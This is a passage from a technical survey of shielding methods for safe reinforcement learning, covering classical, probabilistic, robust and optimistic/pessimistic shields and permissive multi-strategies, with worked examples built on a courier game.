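*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) moves the permitted actions out of the game and into a separate shield. The agent can then be any learning program, including a neural network, and the environment can be an MDP that nobody has modelled in full. The shield needs only a coarse model of the features that matter for safety.

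Alshiekh and colleagues' running example is a tank that holds 100 litres of hot water and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for three seconds. The agent learns to minimise the heater's energy use, which depends on the water level in an unknown way. To build the shield, they treat the environment as an opponent that may pick any flow within these limits. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add six litres in three seconds and fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4, because three seconds with the valve shut could drain three litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

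Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct as long as the real environment stays within the coarse model. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, that action would make a violation possible whatever the agent did next.

A post-shield, which filters actions after the agent chooses them, works even with an agent that has finished learning or that cannot take a list of permitted actions as input. But if the courier proposes "short" and the shield substitutes "long", the learning algorithm needs a rule for assigning credit. One rule penalizes the rejected proposal, so the agent learns to avoid it without ever crashing. The other credits "short" with whatever "long" earned, in which case the agent may go on proposing "short" forever. Neither rule ensures that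 the final strategy is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent then learns about several actions in each step, because it can also update its estimates for all the rejected ones.

Any learning algorithm that converges on MDPs still converges when a shield filters its actions, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. This holds only if the learner can observe the shield's internal state and the rule for replacing unsafe actions does not change over time.

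The 2017 experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. No shield took more than two seconds to compute.

- On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best route. Agents that proposed one action at a time, or received penalties, settled for worse ones.
- The car learned to drive around a block with a neural network. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
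- In Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. It prevented every violation and left the score unchanged.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all reached an optimal strategy, but the shielded ones got there much sooner.

A shield can speed up learning because the agent spends no time on actions that end in failure. The evidence for this comes from small tests with simple constraints, and the shield had an exact model in both grid worlds.

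### A shielding tool for games with chance

Nine years later, few reinforcement learning researchers used shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, blame the lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to write a formal model. Their Python library, TempestPy, builds shields for MDPs and for stochastic games with several players, and attaches them to standard learning programs in a few lines of code. For each action, it computes

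$$\text{risk}(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\; m(s'),$$

where $m(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can guarantee from $s'$. The shield permits the action if the risk is at most a chosen limit $\delta$.

With $\delta = 0$, the permitted actions are those that pruning keeps. In the courier game, "long" has risk 0 and "squeeze through" has risk 0.2, while "short" has risk 0.1 because the courier can still retreat at the barrier. A limit of 0.15 would allow "short" but not "squeeze through". Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such limits apply to one action at a time and do not bound the risk of a whole run.

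The new version uses a sound algorithm to compute risks in stochastic games, so the results hold against the worst-case behaviour of the opposing players. Earlier versions did this only for MDPs.

Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded and unshielded learners on two small grids, averaging over five runs. On the first, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava and slipped sideways with probability 0.1. With limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agent kept its distance from the lava and earned a high reward early on with only a few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

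On the second grid, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by another player, and the limit was 0. The shielded agent quickly learned the route and avoided the other player, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid capture. The shield was designed to allow for any behavior by the other player, which in fact walked a fixed patrol. The experiment shows that planning for the worst case left enough freedom to finish the task, but it did not test the guarantee against an adversarial player.

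TempestPy lists every state of the model explicitly, which restricts it to small games. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add compressed representations. Until then, the main remedy is to model only what matters for safety, as Alshiekh and colleagues did. For example, the Pac-Man map in the next group of experiments has 28 free cells that may hold coins, so there are up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins for each position of the players. Coins affect the score but not whether the ghost catches Pac-Man, and leaving them out reduces the model from more than a trillion states to 4,624.

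### When the probabilities are uncertain

When the limit is above zero, the probabilities matter again, and they usually come from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build shields from sets of possible probabilities. They use a robust MDP, in which the agent chooses an action and an imaginary opponent chooses the least favourable probabilities from the set.

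Suppose a simulator sends the courier to the ledge on 10 of 100 short trips. The best single estimate of the probability is 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.049 to 0.176. If the courier may crash with probability at most 0.15, a shield that uses the estimate permits "short", but a robust shield blocks it until more data narrow the interval. If no risk is acceptable, one observed trip to the ledge is enough to rule the action out.

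Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every strategy their shield allows keeps the probability of a violation below the limit for all probabilities in the sets. The agent also loses little reward compared with the best safe strategy, and the loss shrinks as the sets tighten. Both results hold for the real environment if the sets contain its true probabilities, and the confidence that they do was 95% in the experiments.

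The experiments used two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid with bombs and a media-streaming buffer. The models behind the shields had between 225 and 4,950 states, and the required probability of safety ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required probability except in a slippery version of Pac-Man, where small samples left the sets so wide that no robust shield could meet it. With enough data, agents with robust shields earned nearly as much reward as agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields were built from single estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

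The measured safety rates are weak evidence that the agents meet the stricter limits, so the guarantee depends on the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and an agent that is safe in only 90% of episodes has a 21% chance of completing 15 without a violation.

This method samples every action before the shield exists, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real machine. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the agent collect data while a shield is already active, and recompute the shield as the estimates improve. They assume that the transition graph is known and only the probabilities are missing. However, a cautious shield can block the actions that would supply the missing data. If an action's risk is known only to lie between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks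 the action, so the agent never tries it and the interval never narrows. An optimistic shield assumes 10% and permits the action, which makes training somewhat less safe.

A hard constraint avoids this trap, because the known graph already settles which actions are safe.

### When the model leaves out a transition

All these guarantees fail if the model omits a transition that leads to danger. Suppose the courier's model lacks the ledge, so that "short" always seems to lead to the gate. Pruning then deletes only "squeeze through", and one short trip in ten ends in a crash even with the shield on. Adding a transition that cannot occur never makes the agent less safe, though it may cause pruning to remove useful actions, so a designer who is unsure about a transition should include it.

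Data can reveal a missing transition but cannot rule one out. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note, an outcome that has never appeared in any number of samples may still have a small positive probability. Without further assumptions, every action might lead to a crash, and no action would pass a hard constraint. Their way out is to assume that every transition that can occur has at least some known probability $p_{\min}$. For an action that has led to the same state in all $n$ samples, their test excludes any other outcome once

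$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{-\ln(1-p_{\min})},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted chance of error for a single transition. The courier game has eight states with at most two actions each, so there are at most 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 conceivable transitions. Spreading a total error of 0.05 evenly over them gives $\tau \approx 0.0004$. The test then needs 82 samples of the action if $p_{\min} = 0.1$, 850 if it is 0.01, and 8,537 if it is 0.001. Even then the result is 95% confidence in the graph rather than certainty, and it depends on a value of $p_{\min}$ that has to come from somewhere other than the samples.

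Another weakness of Alshiekh and colleagues' construction is that the shield stops filtering actions just when the coarse model proves wrong. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game moves to a state that counts as won for the agent, because the agent is responsible only for environments that fit the model. Every action is permitted from that state. A designer can instead use an assumption monitor, which treats that moment as an alarm and switches to a fallback.

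Alshiekh and colleagues accept that an agent needs some model of danger, because it cannot otherwise know which actions to avoid before trying them. The model can account for some errors in advance, such as delayed observations. Cano Córdoba developed shields that handle these delays and tested them on cars in a driving simulator.

### What a hard constraint costs the learner

A shield can also keep an agent safe but leave it unable to do its job well. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, measured this in a deterministic network-defence game, where the agent defends five computers against an opponent. The database and its backup must never be compromised or destroyed at the same time, and at least three computers must stay in operation. The opponent may use its "destroy" action at most twice.

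The game has 150,000 positions, of which 100,000 already violate the constraint. Pruning finished after four rounds and left 23,730 safe positions. (Each extra computer multiplies the number of positions by five, so a network of ten would have about 469 million.) Hsain and Almuhammadi then let two learners, one for each side, play inside the safe region. The agent's reward rose with the share of computers that were "clean", or free of the attacker. They repeated this for four variations of the game, with ten training runs each.

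| Variation | Safe positions | Share of the agent's actions permitted | Clean computers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| original network | 23,730 | 72% | 53.9% |
| 13 links between computers instead of 6 | 23,310 | 71% | 22.7% |
| no limit on "destroy" | 20,526 | 46% | 47.5% |
| two computers in operation are enough | 33,966 | 82% | 77.9% |
| one shortcut for the attacker removed | 23,858 | 73% | 80.7% |

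The agent has a safe strategy in all five games. Relaxing the constraint from three working computers to two, with everything else unchanged, raised the share of clean computers by 24 percentage points. A likely reason is that, under the game's rules, a compromised computer can become clean again only after time offline, so a minimum number of working computers limits how many the agent can clean at once.

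The size of the safe region is a poor guide to how much task performance the agent loses. The network with 13 links and the network without the shortcut differ by only 548 safe positions, but the agent kept 22.7% of the computers clean in the first and 80.7% in the second. Extra links help the attacker spread faster without removing many of the agent's safe responses. By contrast, removing the limit on "destroy" cut the share of permitted actions from 72% to 46% but lowered the share of clean computers by only about 6 percentage points, because the attacker can destroy only computers that it has already compromised.

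The percentages describe what these particular learners achieved, and the best possible strategies might do better. The learners saw the condition of each computer but not how many "destroy" actions the opponent had left, although the actions the shield allows depend on that number. The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues requires the learner to see the shield's internal state, so it does not apply to these learners.

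## Shields that allow a small probability of violation

Pruning removes any action that could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. If the short route led to the ledge once in a million trips instead of once in ten, the courier would still have to take the long route. A threshold constraint instead limits the probability of a violation over the whole run. This makes shielding harder, because a shield must allow or block actions one at a time.

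### What the courier gains from risk

Suppose the courier takes "short" with probability $p$ and squeezes through at the barrier with probability $q$. The worst opponent for both success and safety is one that always blocks and always delays. Against it,

$$\Pr(\text{goal}) = 0.6 + p\,(0.72q - 0.6), \qquad \Pr(\text{crash}) = p\,(0.1 + 0.18q).$$

A courier who ever takes the short route should always squeeze through, because raising $q$ increases the ratio of success gained to risk taken. With $q=1$, the courier guarantees success with probability $0.60 + 0.12p$ and crashes with probability $0.28p$, so each percentage point of crash risk adds 3/7 of a percentage point to the guaranteed success probability. Over a hundred trips, switching from the long route to the short one adds an average of 12 deliveries and 28 crashes.

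If $\nu$ is the permitted crash probability, the best guarantee is $0.60 + \tfrac{3}{7}\nu$ for $\nu \le 0.28$. At $\nu = 0.14$ this is 0.66, which the courier achieves by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two routes.

No deterministic strategy does as well. Always taking the short route and squeezing through breaks the limit, and always taking it and retreating delivers nothing when the opponent blocks, so the best deterministic choice is the long route, with 0.60. But the limit of 0.14 holds only on average over the coin toss. If the toss selects the short route, the crash risk is 0.28. That may suit the operator of a large fleet better than somebody who cares about a single trip.

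A crash penalty cannot replace the limit. If each delivery earns 1 point, the courier should always take the short route when the penalty is below 3/7 of a point (the 0.43 calculated earlier) and always take the long route when it is above. At exactly 3/7, every value of $p$ gives the same expected score, so no penalty makes the fair coin the only best choice.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example where no weighted sum of rewards produces the required strategy. Its method changes the weights while the agent acts and adds them to the state the agent observes. For the courier, the penalty would rise while crashes exceeded the limit and fall while they stayed below it, so the courier would mix short and long trips.

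### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that tolerates some risk, and presented it again in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). As before, $\text{risk}(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The δ-shield permits $a$ if

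$$\delta \cdot \text{risk}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_b \text{risk}(s,b).$$

With $\delta = 1$, the shield permits only the safest actions. With $\delta = 0.5$, it permits actions with up to twice the minimum risk, and with $\delta = 0$ it permits every action.

The comparison rules out all risk where a riskless action exists, because its right-hand side is then zero. In the courier game, the δ-shield deletes "short" and "squeeze through" for every positive $\delta$, as pruning does. An additive variant avoids this by permitting any action whose risk exceeds the minimum by at most $\delta$. *TEMPEST* (2021) describes a tool that builds shields for turn-based stochastic games by comparing probabilities of staying safe instead of risks. With a factor of 0.8, an action's safety probability must be at least 80% of the best available. The best here is 1, and "short" has 0.9 and "squeeze through" 0.8, so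 both are permitted.

Jansen and colleagues tested the original shield on Pac-Man. They first observed the ghosts in small mazes and turned their moves into fixed probabilities, which made the game an MDP. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$, and the shield looked only ten steps ahead. These are the averages over 300 training games:

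| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but its ten-step horizon was sometimes too short to reveal in time that three or four ghosts could surround Pac-Man. Building the shield for the largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core. In a second test, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse with other vehicles, and shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%.

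These early experiments measured learning speed and success. They did not test a limit on total risk, because the δ-shield doesn't enforce one. Jansen and colleagues warn that a series of bad choices can still make a violation very likely. They also consider rating each action by the worst the agent could do afterwards. That would give a guarantee, but it could leave some states with no permitted action.

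### How acceptable risks add up

We calculate $\text{risk}(s,a)$ assuming that the agent will be as careful as possible from the next step on. An additive shield with $\delta = 0.2$ therefore permits both "short" (risk 0.1) and "squeeze through" (risk 0.2), and a courier who takes both actions has a 0.28 probability of crashing.

The longer the run, the further the total probability of a crash can exceed the shield's per-step limit $\delta$. Suppose each of 50 steps offers one action with no risk and one with a 1% chance of a crash. A shield with $\delta = 0.01$ permits the risky action every time, and an agent that always takes it crashes with probability $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$.

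Lowering $\delta$ to the limit for the whole run doesn't solve the problem either. If the courier's limit is 0.14 and the additive shield uses $\delta = 0.14$, the shield blocks squeezing through. The fair-coin strategy meets the limit exactly, but under this shield it completes the task with probability 0.30 instead of 0.66.

Heck and colleagues use a small MDP to show that a shield needs a record of the past. The agent encounters three hazards, each of which causes a violation with probability 0.1 unless avoided. It can avoid the first two but not the third. With a limit of 0.2, the agent may accept one of the avoidable hazards, for a total risk of 0.19, but not both, which would give 0.271. The shield can therefore allow the second hazard only if the agent avoided the first.

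### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's proposed choice and returns the choice to carry out. A choice is a probability distribution over actions, and the history contains all earlier choices and the actions that resulted. The earlier choices matter in the courier game because a courier at the barrier has always gone short, whatever probability it gave that action. With a limit of 0.14, the courier may squeeze through if that probability was 1/2, but not if it was 1.

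They ask for two guarantees:

- **Strong safety:** whatever strategy the agent proposes, the strategy that results from shielding violates the constraint with probability at most $\nu$.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's strategy already meets the limit, the shield never changes any of its choices.

A classical shield, the pruned table of permitted actions, provides both when the limit $\nu$ is 0. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield provides both.

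Suppose the probability of violating the constraint may be at most 0.5. A fair coin sends the agent into a left room or a right room, each of which offers a safe action and a risky action that always causes a violation. An agent that takes the risky action in only one of the rooms meets the limit exactly, but one that takes it whichever room it enters violates the constraint with probability 1.

Suppose the reckless agent enters the left room and proposes the risky action. The shield can do one of two things.

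1. **It changes the choice.** It must then do the same to an agent that would have been careful in the right room, since the two agents have behaved identically so far. But that agent meets the limit, so the shield is not strongly permissive.
2. **It lets the choice through.** To be strongly safe, it must then stop the reckless agent in the right room. There, the reckless agent looks exactly like one that would have been careful in the left room. That agent also meets the limit, so again the shield is not strongly permissive.

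The same argument works for other limits if we change the initial odds. For a limit of 0.1, the agent enters each room with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes safely.

The limit is hard to enforce because it depends on everything the agent might do, while the shield has information only about the current play. Some MDPs do not have this problem. In the courier game with the opponent's moves fixed, for example, all the risky choices lie on a single path, so a shield can add up the exact risk as the courier moves.

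### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can fill the gap in its knowledge with an assumption about the branches it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. Let $m(s)$ be the lowest possible probability of a violation from state $s$, and $m(s,d)$ the lowest possible after making choice $d$ in $s$. At step $t$, the incurred risk is

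$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[\,m(s_k,d_k) - m(s_k)\,\big],$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$. Each term is the extra risk from one choice, weighted by the probability of reaching the point where the agent makes it. The optimistic shield permits a choice as long as the sum stays at or below $\nu - m(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

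The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It uses the highest possible probabilities of a violation, $M(s)$ and $M(s,d)$, and adds up how far the agent has stayed below them:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big[\,M(s_k) - M(s_k,d_k)\,\big].$$

It permits a choice that goes beyond the safest actions only if this sum is at least $M(s_0) - \nu$.

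For the courier with a limit of 0.14, the incurred risk is $0.1p$ at the start and $0.1p + 0.18pq$ at the barrier, which is the full crash probability. The pessimistic shield starts from $M(\text{start}) = 0.28$ and requires $0.28(1-p) \ge 0.14$, so it permits "short" with probability at most 1/2. If the opponent always blocks and always delays, the shields give these results, with the probability of success first and the probability of a crash second:

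| The courier proposes | No shield | Additive, δ = 0.14 | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always short, always squeeze | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0 / 0.10 | 0 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0 |
| short half the time, always squeeze | 0.66 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.66 / 0.14 | 0.66 / 0.14 |
| always short, squeeze one time in five | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.60 / 0 |

The first row shows a weakness of correcting an agent halfway through its plan. The optimistic shield lets the courier start on the short route and then makes it retreat. The courier runs a 10% risk of crashing and delivers nothing, although 0.66 was achievable within the limit. An agent can adapt to the corrections only if it learns with the shield in place.

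In general, the optimistic shield is strongly permissive but not strongly safe. In the example with two rooms, it calculates an incurred risk of 0.5 in whichever room the agent enters, so it allows the reckless agent's choices in both. It is still safe in a weaker sense, because the choices on any one play agree with at least one strategy that meets the limit.

The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but interferes more. It blocks every risky choice in both rooms because the agent might have taken the risky action in the other room. It is permissive in a weaker sense, since it interferes only when the choices so far are consistent with some strategy that breaks the limit. Heck and colleagues describe the pessimistic attitude as "guilty until proven innocent" and the optimistic one as "innocent until proven guilty".

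The δ-shield provides neither of the weaker guarantees. For example, suppose an MDP has one action with no risk and one whose risk equals the limit. Every strategy is acceptable, but the original δ-shield blocks the second action.

### Saturated shields

Safety does not require blocking the risky action in both rooms. A shield could permit the action in one room and forbid it in the other. It could also permit the action with probability at most $x$ in the left room and at most $1-x$ in the right, for any $x$ between 0 and 1. Each of these shields keeps the total risk at or below 0.5, but would become unsafe if it permitted any additional strategy. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated.

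Every MDP has a saturated shield for every limit on the probability of violation that some strategy can meet. The general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm, but linear programming can compute a saturated shield for MDPs without loops. There are usually many saturated shields, and choosing between them means choosing which of the agent's risks to allow. For example, the safety constraint alone doesn't determine whether to allow all of the risk in the left room or in the right room.

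The optimistic shield permits exactly the choices that at least one saturated shield permits. Heck and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic shield permits exactly the choices that every saturated shield permits, but the courier game is a counterexample. In that game, with the opponent's moves fixed, the optimistic shield is both strongly safe and strongly permissive, so it is the only saturated shield. It lets the courier go short with probability 1 and intervenes at the barrier if necessary. The pessimistic shield blocks that choice at the start.

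### Building a shield from an agent's behaviour

Nobody has a general algorithm for saturated shields, so Heck and colleagues approach them step by step. The offline construction uses a log of an agent's proposed choices, each with its history.

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice from the log and add it to the permitted ones, along with the earlier choices that lead to it.
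3. Compute the highest probability of a violation that any strategy could now reach under the shield.
4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most $\nu$, and discard it otherwise.

In the two rooms, the shield permits whichever risky action comes first in the log and rejects the other. A useless risk early in the log can therefore use up the budget for a useful one later. The shield is strongly safe at every stage, and as the log grows, the choices it permits approach those of some saturated shield.

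The online construction needs no log. It keeps the shield fixed during each episode and then tries to add the choices the agent proposed. The shield blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time, and permits it from the next episode if the total risk stays within the limit.

Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. The first risky choice would fit the budget in whichever room the agent entered, so the shield would allow it immediately. The reckless agent would therefore be able to take its risky choice in both rooms.

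### Results on benchmarks

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids. Each had three agents: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one and one that acted at random. With three limits per agent, this made 36 combinations. For the greedy agents with a limit of 0.2, the table gives the probability of a violation and the share of choices the shield left unchanged:

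| Model | States | No shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 0, 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 94% | 0.125, 97% |
| power management | 797 | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| smaller drone grid | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| larger drone grid | 87,000 | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

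The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. Its results depend on how well $\delta$ suits the model. On the larger drone grid, it permitted more of the greedy agent's choices than the constructed shields did and still met the limit, but nothing guaranteed this in advance.

The pessimistic shield permitted about as little as the classical one on every benchmark. The optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield, and it let the random agent in the corridor violate the constraint with probability 0.73, although the limit was 0.2.

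The risks for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulations with 50-step episodes, while the others were calculated exactly. In the power-management model, the optimistic shield permitted almost every choice of the greedy agent, so its risk should be close to the 0.479 found without a shield. The simulations put it at 0.165, probably because they missed violations after step 50. The online shield's safety doesn't depend on these measurements because it has been proved.

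The offline shields used a million steps of recorded behaviour, but in most models about 40,000 steps gave nearly all the improvement. They helped little when an agent rarely repeated a history. For the random agent on the smaller drone grid, the offline shield permitted 72% of choices, the same as the classical one. A version that used only the current state permitted 81%, with a risk of 0.027, but in most other cases memory made the shield more permissive. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 choices per second with a limit of 0.2.

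### Letting the agent divide its risk budget

The impossibility theorem assumes that a shield learns about the agent's plans only from its choices. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent supply more information. Each state carries a budget $b$, the probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. Along with each choice $d$, the agent assigns a budget $\beta(s')$ to every possible next state, subject to

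$$\sum_a d(a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a)(s')\,\beta(s') \;\le\; b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta(s') \ge m(s').$$

The first condition stops the agent from assigning more risk than it has available. The second ensures that it can stay within each budget it assigns.

With a budget of 0.14, a courier using the fair coin can assign 0 to the road, 1 to the ledge and 0.2 to the gate, because the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14. The budget of 0.2 carries over to the barrier and lets the courier squeeze through. In the example with two rooms, the agent can assign all the risk to one room or split it between them, and the shield then enforces that division.

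Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any strategy based on the current state and budget meets the limit, and that the best of these strategies earns as much reward as the best safe strategy in the original MDP. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent must now commit to a risk budget for the branches that the shield won't observe.

In practice, the shield needs an upper bound on the minimum risk $m$. Standard value iteration starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would make the shield too permissive. The shield's construction therefore uses a method that also approaches the risk from above.

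In tests in six small environments, with permitted risks between 0.001 and 0.05, the shielded learner stayed within the permitted risk throughout training. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded learner, and much more slowly when it had to find a detour around lava. It earned more reward than two standard methods for constrained learning, including one that adjusts a penalty during training.

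The agent needs to know the transitions and probabilities that matter for safety. *ProSh* (2025) extends risk budgets to agents without a known model, but its budgets limit an expected discounted cost and its guarantees are only approximate.

### What an opponent changes

Heck et al. and Hamel-De le Court et al. prove their results for MDPs. The impossibility theorem also holds for stochastic games, because every MDP is a stochastic game. The formulas for the optimistic and pessimistic shields cannot be applied directly to games, because they use the probability of the history so far. That probability is undefined until the opponent's strategy is fixed, and observing the opponent's moves does not reveal how likely they were.

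Shielding is sometimes easier when an opponent chooses the branch instead of chance, because each branch then gets the whole risk budget rather than a share of it. If an opponent, rather than a coin toss, chose the room, it could always pick the one where the agent takes more risk. The agent would then meet the limit of 0.5 exactly when it took the risky action with probability at most 0.5 in each room. A shield can check each room separately, so it can be both strongly safe and strongly permissive.

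But planning for both a risk limit and a task is harder, because the game may no longer be determined. Suppose a coin decides whether the agent or the opponent chooses between two endings. In one, the courier delivers the parcel and then crashes. In the other, it returns home safely with the parcel. The agent wants to deliver with probability at least 1/2 and crash with probability at most 1/2, so it needs the first ending with probability exactly 1/2.

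If the opponent commits to a strategy first and chooses the first ending with probability $z$, the agent can choose it with probability $1-z$ and succeed. If the agent commits first, the opponent can always respond in a way that makes the agent fail. Neither player therefore has a strategy that succeeds against every strategy of the other. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (2021) states that what the agent can achieve by committing first is always contained in what it can achieve by committing second, and that the two sets are equal only if the game is determined.

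This problem does not arise in the courier game, because an opponent that always blocks and always delays is the worst case for both success and safety. Against this opponent, no strategy with a crash probability of at most 0.14 succeeds with probability above 0.66, so the guarantee of 0.66 is the best possible.

In other games, when a planner fails to find a suitable strategy, there may be no such opponent to prove that none exists. Graf and colleagues report that for general combinations of expected rewards, nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide if the agent has a suitable strategy, and that the problem is undecidable if the players may not randomise. When the agent must reach several targets with given probabilities, algorithms can approximate the combinations of probabilities it can achieve. An algorithm can decide the question exactly when there are two reward objectives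 and the game is certain to end.

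## Controllers that leave several actions open

Many different shields can keep an agent within the same crash limit, but they differ in which risks they leave open. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) choose between them by assigning a penalty to every action a controller blocks. Their planner produces a multi-strategy, which lists the actions that stay open in each of the agent's states in a stochastic game.

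A multi-strategy is sound if the agent meets the required property whatever the opponent does and however the agent chooses among the open actions. The property can be a limit on the probability of reaching certain states, or on an expected total such as time or energy. The planner searches the sound, memoryless multi-strategies for one with the lowest penalty. In a memoryless multi-strategy, the open actions depend only on the current state.

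### What the courier must block

Suppose blocking any of the courier's actions costs 1. These multi-strategies have the lowest static penalty, which is the sum of the penalties for all blocked actions:

| Crash limit | Open at the start | Open at the barrier | Highest crash probability | Static penalty | Dynamic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | long | squeeze, retreat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | long | squeeze, retreat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
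| 0.1 | short, long | retreat | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.28 | short, long | squeeze, retreat | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0, the planner must block "short". It can leave "squeeze through" open because a courier who always goes long never reaches the barrier. Pruning, however, deletes that action. With a limit of 0.1, "short" can stay open if the planner blocks "squeeze through". With a limit of 0.28, even the most reckless courier stays within the limit, so the planner blocks nothing.

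A pure safety constraint has a single most permissive solution, but a limit of 0.1 on the crash probability does not. Each of the two multi-strategies for that limit allows an action that the other blocks, and allowing both actions would permit a crash probability of 0.28. The two also have the same static penalty, so neither is more permissive by that measure.

The dynamic penalty does. It counts a blocked action only when the agent reaches the state where it would have been available:

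$$\text{pen}_{\text{dyn}} \;=\; \sup_{\sigma,\tau}\; \mathbb{E}^{\sigma,\tau}\Big[\sum_t \ell(s_t)\Big],$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the total penalty for the actions blocked in state $s$, and $\sigma$ ranges over the strategies that use only open actions. Every trip passes through the start, so blocking "short" costs 1. A trip reaches the barrier with probability at most 0.9, so blocking "squeeze through" costs 0.9.

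Because the soundness test covers every combination of open actions, small risks cannot add up to more than the limit, as they could under the additive shield. The cost is that a memoryless multi-strategy also rules out some acceptable behaviour. A courier who goes short one time in three and always squeezes through crashes with probability 0.093, but neither multi-strategy for the limit of 0.1 allows this. (By the impossibility theorem for shields, even remembering the whole history would not always avoid such losses.)

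A low penalty also doesn't mean that the agent will do its task well. The planner still has to find the best strategy for the task using only the open actions. With "squeeze through" blocked, the best strategy is to take the long route, even if "short" is open.

### Opening actions at random

A randomised multi-strategy draws the set of open actions at random each time the agent has to choose. For a crash limit of 0.14, it can use the same fair coin that gave the courier its best guarantee. Both routes are open if the coin lands heads, and only the long one is open if it lands tails. Both actions stay open at the barrier. The penalty is 0.5 because "short" is unavailable half the time. Every deterministic multi-strategy for this limit has a static penalty of at least 1.

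Dräger and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a robot that travels between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. If the expected number of moves must be at most 5, a deterministic multi-strategy has to block one action, going north from one of the locations. A randomised one can open "north" 30% of the time, which lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.7. (The printed example offers only "north" in the other 70% of cases. It should be only "east", since a robot that always went north there could need about 15 moves.)

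An optimal randomised multi-strategy does not always exist. Suppose an agent can wait or go, and must eventually go with probability one. Blocking "wait" with any probability $\varepsilon > 0$ on each turn guarantees this, at a static penalty of $\varepsilon$. Never blocking it would let the agent wait forever, so the penalty can be arbitrarily close to zero but never zero. Dräger and colleagues left open whether the same can happen with dynamic penalties.

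### Computing a multi-strategy

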